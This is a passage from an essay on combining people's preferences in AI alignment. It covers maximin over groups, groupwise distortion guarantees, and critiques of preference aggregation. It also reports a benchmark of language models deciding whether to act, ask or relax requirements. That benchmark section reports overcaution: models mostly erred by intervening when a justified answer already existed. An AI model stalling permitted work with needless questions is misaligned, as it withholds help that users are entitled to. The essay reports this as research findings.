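Researchers have run the method on language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments on summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simply training a model against itself could be unstable, so it added a step to steady the training and applied the result to large language models. These experiments show that the method can be run at scale, but they do not test the guarantee about average satisfaction. Testing that would require knowing how much each person valued each answer.

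### Raising the worst-served group

Gölz and colleagues also mention methods that sort people into clusters by their choices, fit a reward to each cluster, and train the model to make the lowest expected reward as high as possible. This is maximin applied to groups. It protects minorities, but it can greatly lower the average value people get, as the 55–45 example shows. The larger group gets at most 0.1 from any answer, so maximin gives A ten times out of eleven. Both groups then get an expected 0.09, although always giving B would average 0.45. If we instead rescale each group's values so that its favourite counts as 1, the model gives each answer half the time, and the average is 0.25 on the original scale.

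A company that knows something about its users can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with two equally large groups that prefer opposite answers, each valuing its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Using the same lottery over the two answers for everyone gives an average value of one half, while giving each group its favourite gives an average of 1.

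Training separately for each group is easy if no user belongs to more than one. But a user may be a student, a parent and a beginner, and can receive only one answer at a time. Training separately for every combination of K groups could mean solving 2ᴷ training problems, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one lottery per group. When a user arrives, their algorithm blends the lotteries of all the user's groups, asks the user for one comparison and updates those lotteries. With enough comparisons, the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population holds for every group, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though more users are needed overall when some groups are small.

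The worst-case guarantee is no better than before, because the groups people belong to may be unrelated to what they want. But if nearly all the members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for game-theoretic training. The worst-served group therefore got roughly 93 per cent of what its own best lottery would have given it, instead of 78 per cent. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison for each person from the ratings, so the test shows that the algorithm works when people choose as the theory assumes. They also ran a smaller study on six answers to a question, using ratings that a language model invented.

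The methods give different results in the three examples if people choose without error. For the third row, we also have to assume that the company knows how much each group gains and that a second choice in the cycle is worth half as much as a first.

| Method | Cycle among A, B and C | 55 against 45 | The plot of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted reward | all three tie | A | Y |
| Game-theoretic training | each a third of the time | A | Y |
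| Raising the worst-served group | each a third of the time | A ten times in eleven | Z, or a coin toss between X and Y |
| Separate answers for each group | everyone's favourite | A for the 55, B for the 45 | impossible |

Giving people separate answers seems best where possible, but the neighbours share one plot, and many of a language model's answers affect people other than the user. For example, a landlord and a tenant might each be delighted with advice that harms the other.

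### Whether a model knows when to ask

A model that has learned how to weigh people's wishes may still receive a request that doesn't say enough about those wishes. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tested what language models do in this situation by giving four models 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching two sides of a market. The model could act, ask about a missing preference, ask which rule to use, or propose relaxing a requirement. An exact computer program worked out the right response to each puzzle.

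The puzzles came in pairs that differed in whether the missing information mattered. In one example, four residents rank four apartments and want the one whose worst ranking by any resident is as good as possible.

- **Missing preference:** in one version, the first apartment wins whichever way a resident's missing comparison goes, so the model should choose it. In the other version, the missing comparison decides between two apartments, so the model should ask.
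- **Missing rule:** if the rule is either the best average rank or the most first choices, the fourth apartment wins both ways and the model should choose it. If the rule might also be to protect the worst-off resident, the first apartment could win, so the model should ask. Choosing the fourth because two rules out of three favour it counts as an error, since nobody has said that a majority of rules decides.
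- **Impossible requirements:** with a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, one apartment qualifies. If the rent limit is 7,000, none does. The model should then propose raising the rent limit to 10,000 or the commute to 52 minutes, and name the apartment that would qualify.

| Model | Right decision | Right on both puzzles in a pair | Right decision with acceptable details |
|---|---|---|---|
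| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, the OpenAI and Anthropic models with the fullest error counts, mostly failed by intervening when they could have acted. Puzzles that already had a justified answer accounted for 303 of Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude's 551. Claude was least accurate on missing rules, with 76 per cent of its decisions right, compared with 90 per cent for missing preferences and 96 per cent for requirements.

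The last column of the table is less informative about the models than it seems. Astra correctly decided to relax a requirement in all 720 puzzles that called for it, but every response failed the check on details because it left a required field empty. The original instructions did not consistently specify that field. On a subset of 2,160 puzzles, spelling out the required format raised Astra's score for complete responses from 51 to 94 per cent, and asking for supporting evidence as well raised it to 97 per cent.

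Clearer instructions also improved the decisions. With both additions, Astra's score rose from 92.6 to 97.6 per cent, Claude's from 85.7 to 94.2 and Gemini's from 92.1 to 97.0. Listing which apartment would win under each rule, for example, probably makes it easier to see whether the rules agree. Simply reminding the models that they could intervene made little difference.

These results are encouraging for a council that wants help with a well-defined choice. But the puzzles listed every rule that might apply and left only one thing uncertain at a time. Three neighbours who ask for "the best plan for all of us" have not listed the possible meanings of "best". A model that doesn't notice this ambiguity won't ask about it, even if it would apply the test well once someone pointed the ambiguity out.

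### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

The methods so far try to combine people's preferences better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong aim. In the paper's view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often only when they have to choose, so preferences are not basic facts for a machine to collect. People may also have no settled preference between options that involve very different values.

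They make several objections to aggregation. A rater who picks the answer that follows instructions better has judged it by one standard and may not think it better overall, so adding up such judgements doesn't measure anyone's welfare. People may also want things that nobody ought to help them get. Finding the option that maximises an aggregate is computationally intractable. People also have reasons to misreport what they want. Finally, a single ranking ignores the many purposes for which people use AI systems.

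Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good tutor or a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. They still see a use for fitted rewards in systems with narrow tasks. Someone who buys groceries or plans a journey usually knows how to trade price against quality or time against comfort, and a reward can represent that trade-off. They describe their paper as a broad critical review rather than a decisive argument for any one claim.

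One possible reply is that an aggregate can be a useful ideal even if nobody can compute it. Korinek and Balwit took this position two years earlier in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). They use social welfare functions, which score outcomes by everyone's welfare, as a benchmark for AI systems that affect many people. They accept that this ideal is unattainable and that in practice society can rank only some outcomes against others. This reply answers the objection about computation, but not the objection that preferences are the wrong thing to add up.

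Korinek and Balwit also give a reason for not leaving each system to its own users. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network. It does what he wants but also polarises politics further, and he doesn't change it. Somebody has to weigh his gain against the harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would agree that such harms matter, since they want agreed standards to limit them. The two groups disagree over whether to weigh the harms by adding up preferences or by asking which standards everyone could accept.

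If stakeholders negotiate over which standard to use and each has a veto, anyone who benefits from the present arrangement can keep it. If a majority decides, its preferences among standards can form a cycle, just as its preferences among answers can. The neighbours might agree that nobody should end up with nothing, which would select plan Z without any measure of how strongly they want things. But Ana could propose that every wish should count equally, and the neighbours would then disagree about standards as they had about plans.

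Still, a negotiated standard has an advantage for whoever loses. When scores are summed, a tenth of a point for each of many people can outweigh any loss to one person, as in James's example of the lost soul. A person who must agree to a standard can ask what justifies her loss, and she can see the standard and object to it before anyone applies it. By contrast, most people who compare answers for a company don't know that they are taking part in a Borda count.

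A company could try to combine the two approaches by asking people which of two answers better meets an agreed standard, and fitting a reward to their choices. This would deal with the complaint that raters' narrow judgements do not measure welfare, because the company would no longer claim that the reward measures it. But people who accept the same standard may apply it differently. If the company fits the reward without accounting for who made each choice, the reward will again rank answers by average win rate, and a small group's serious objection will again count for no more than the number of choices the group made.
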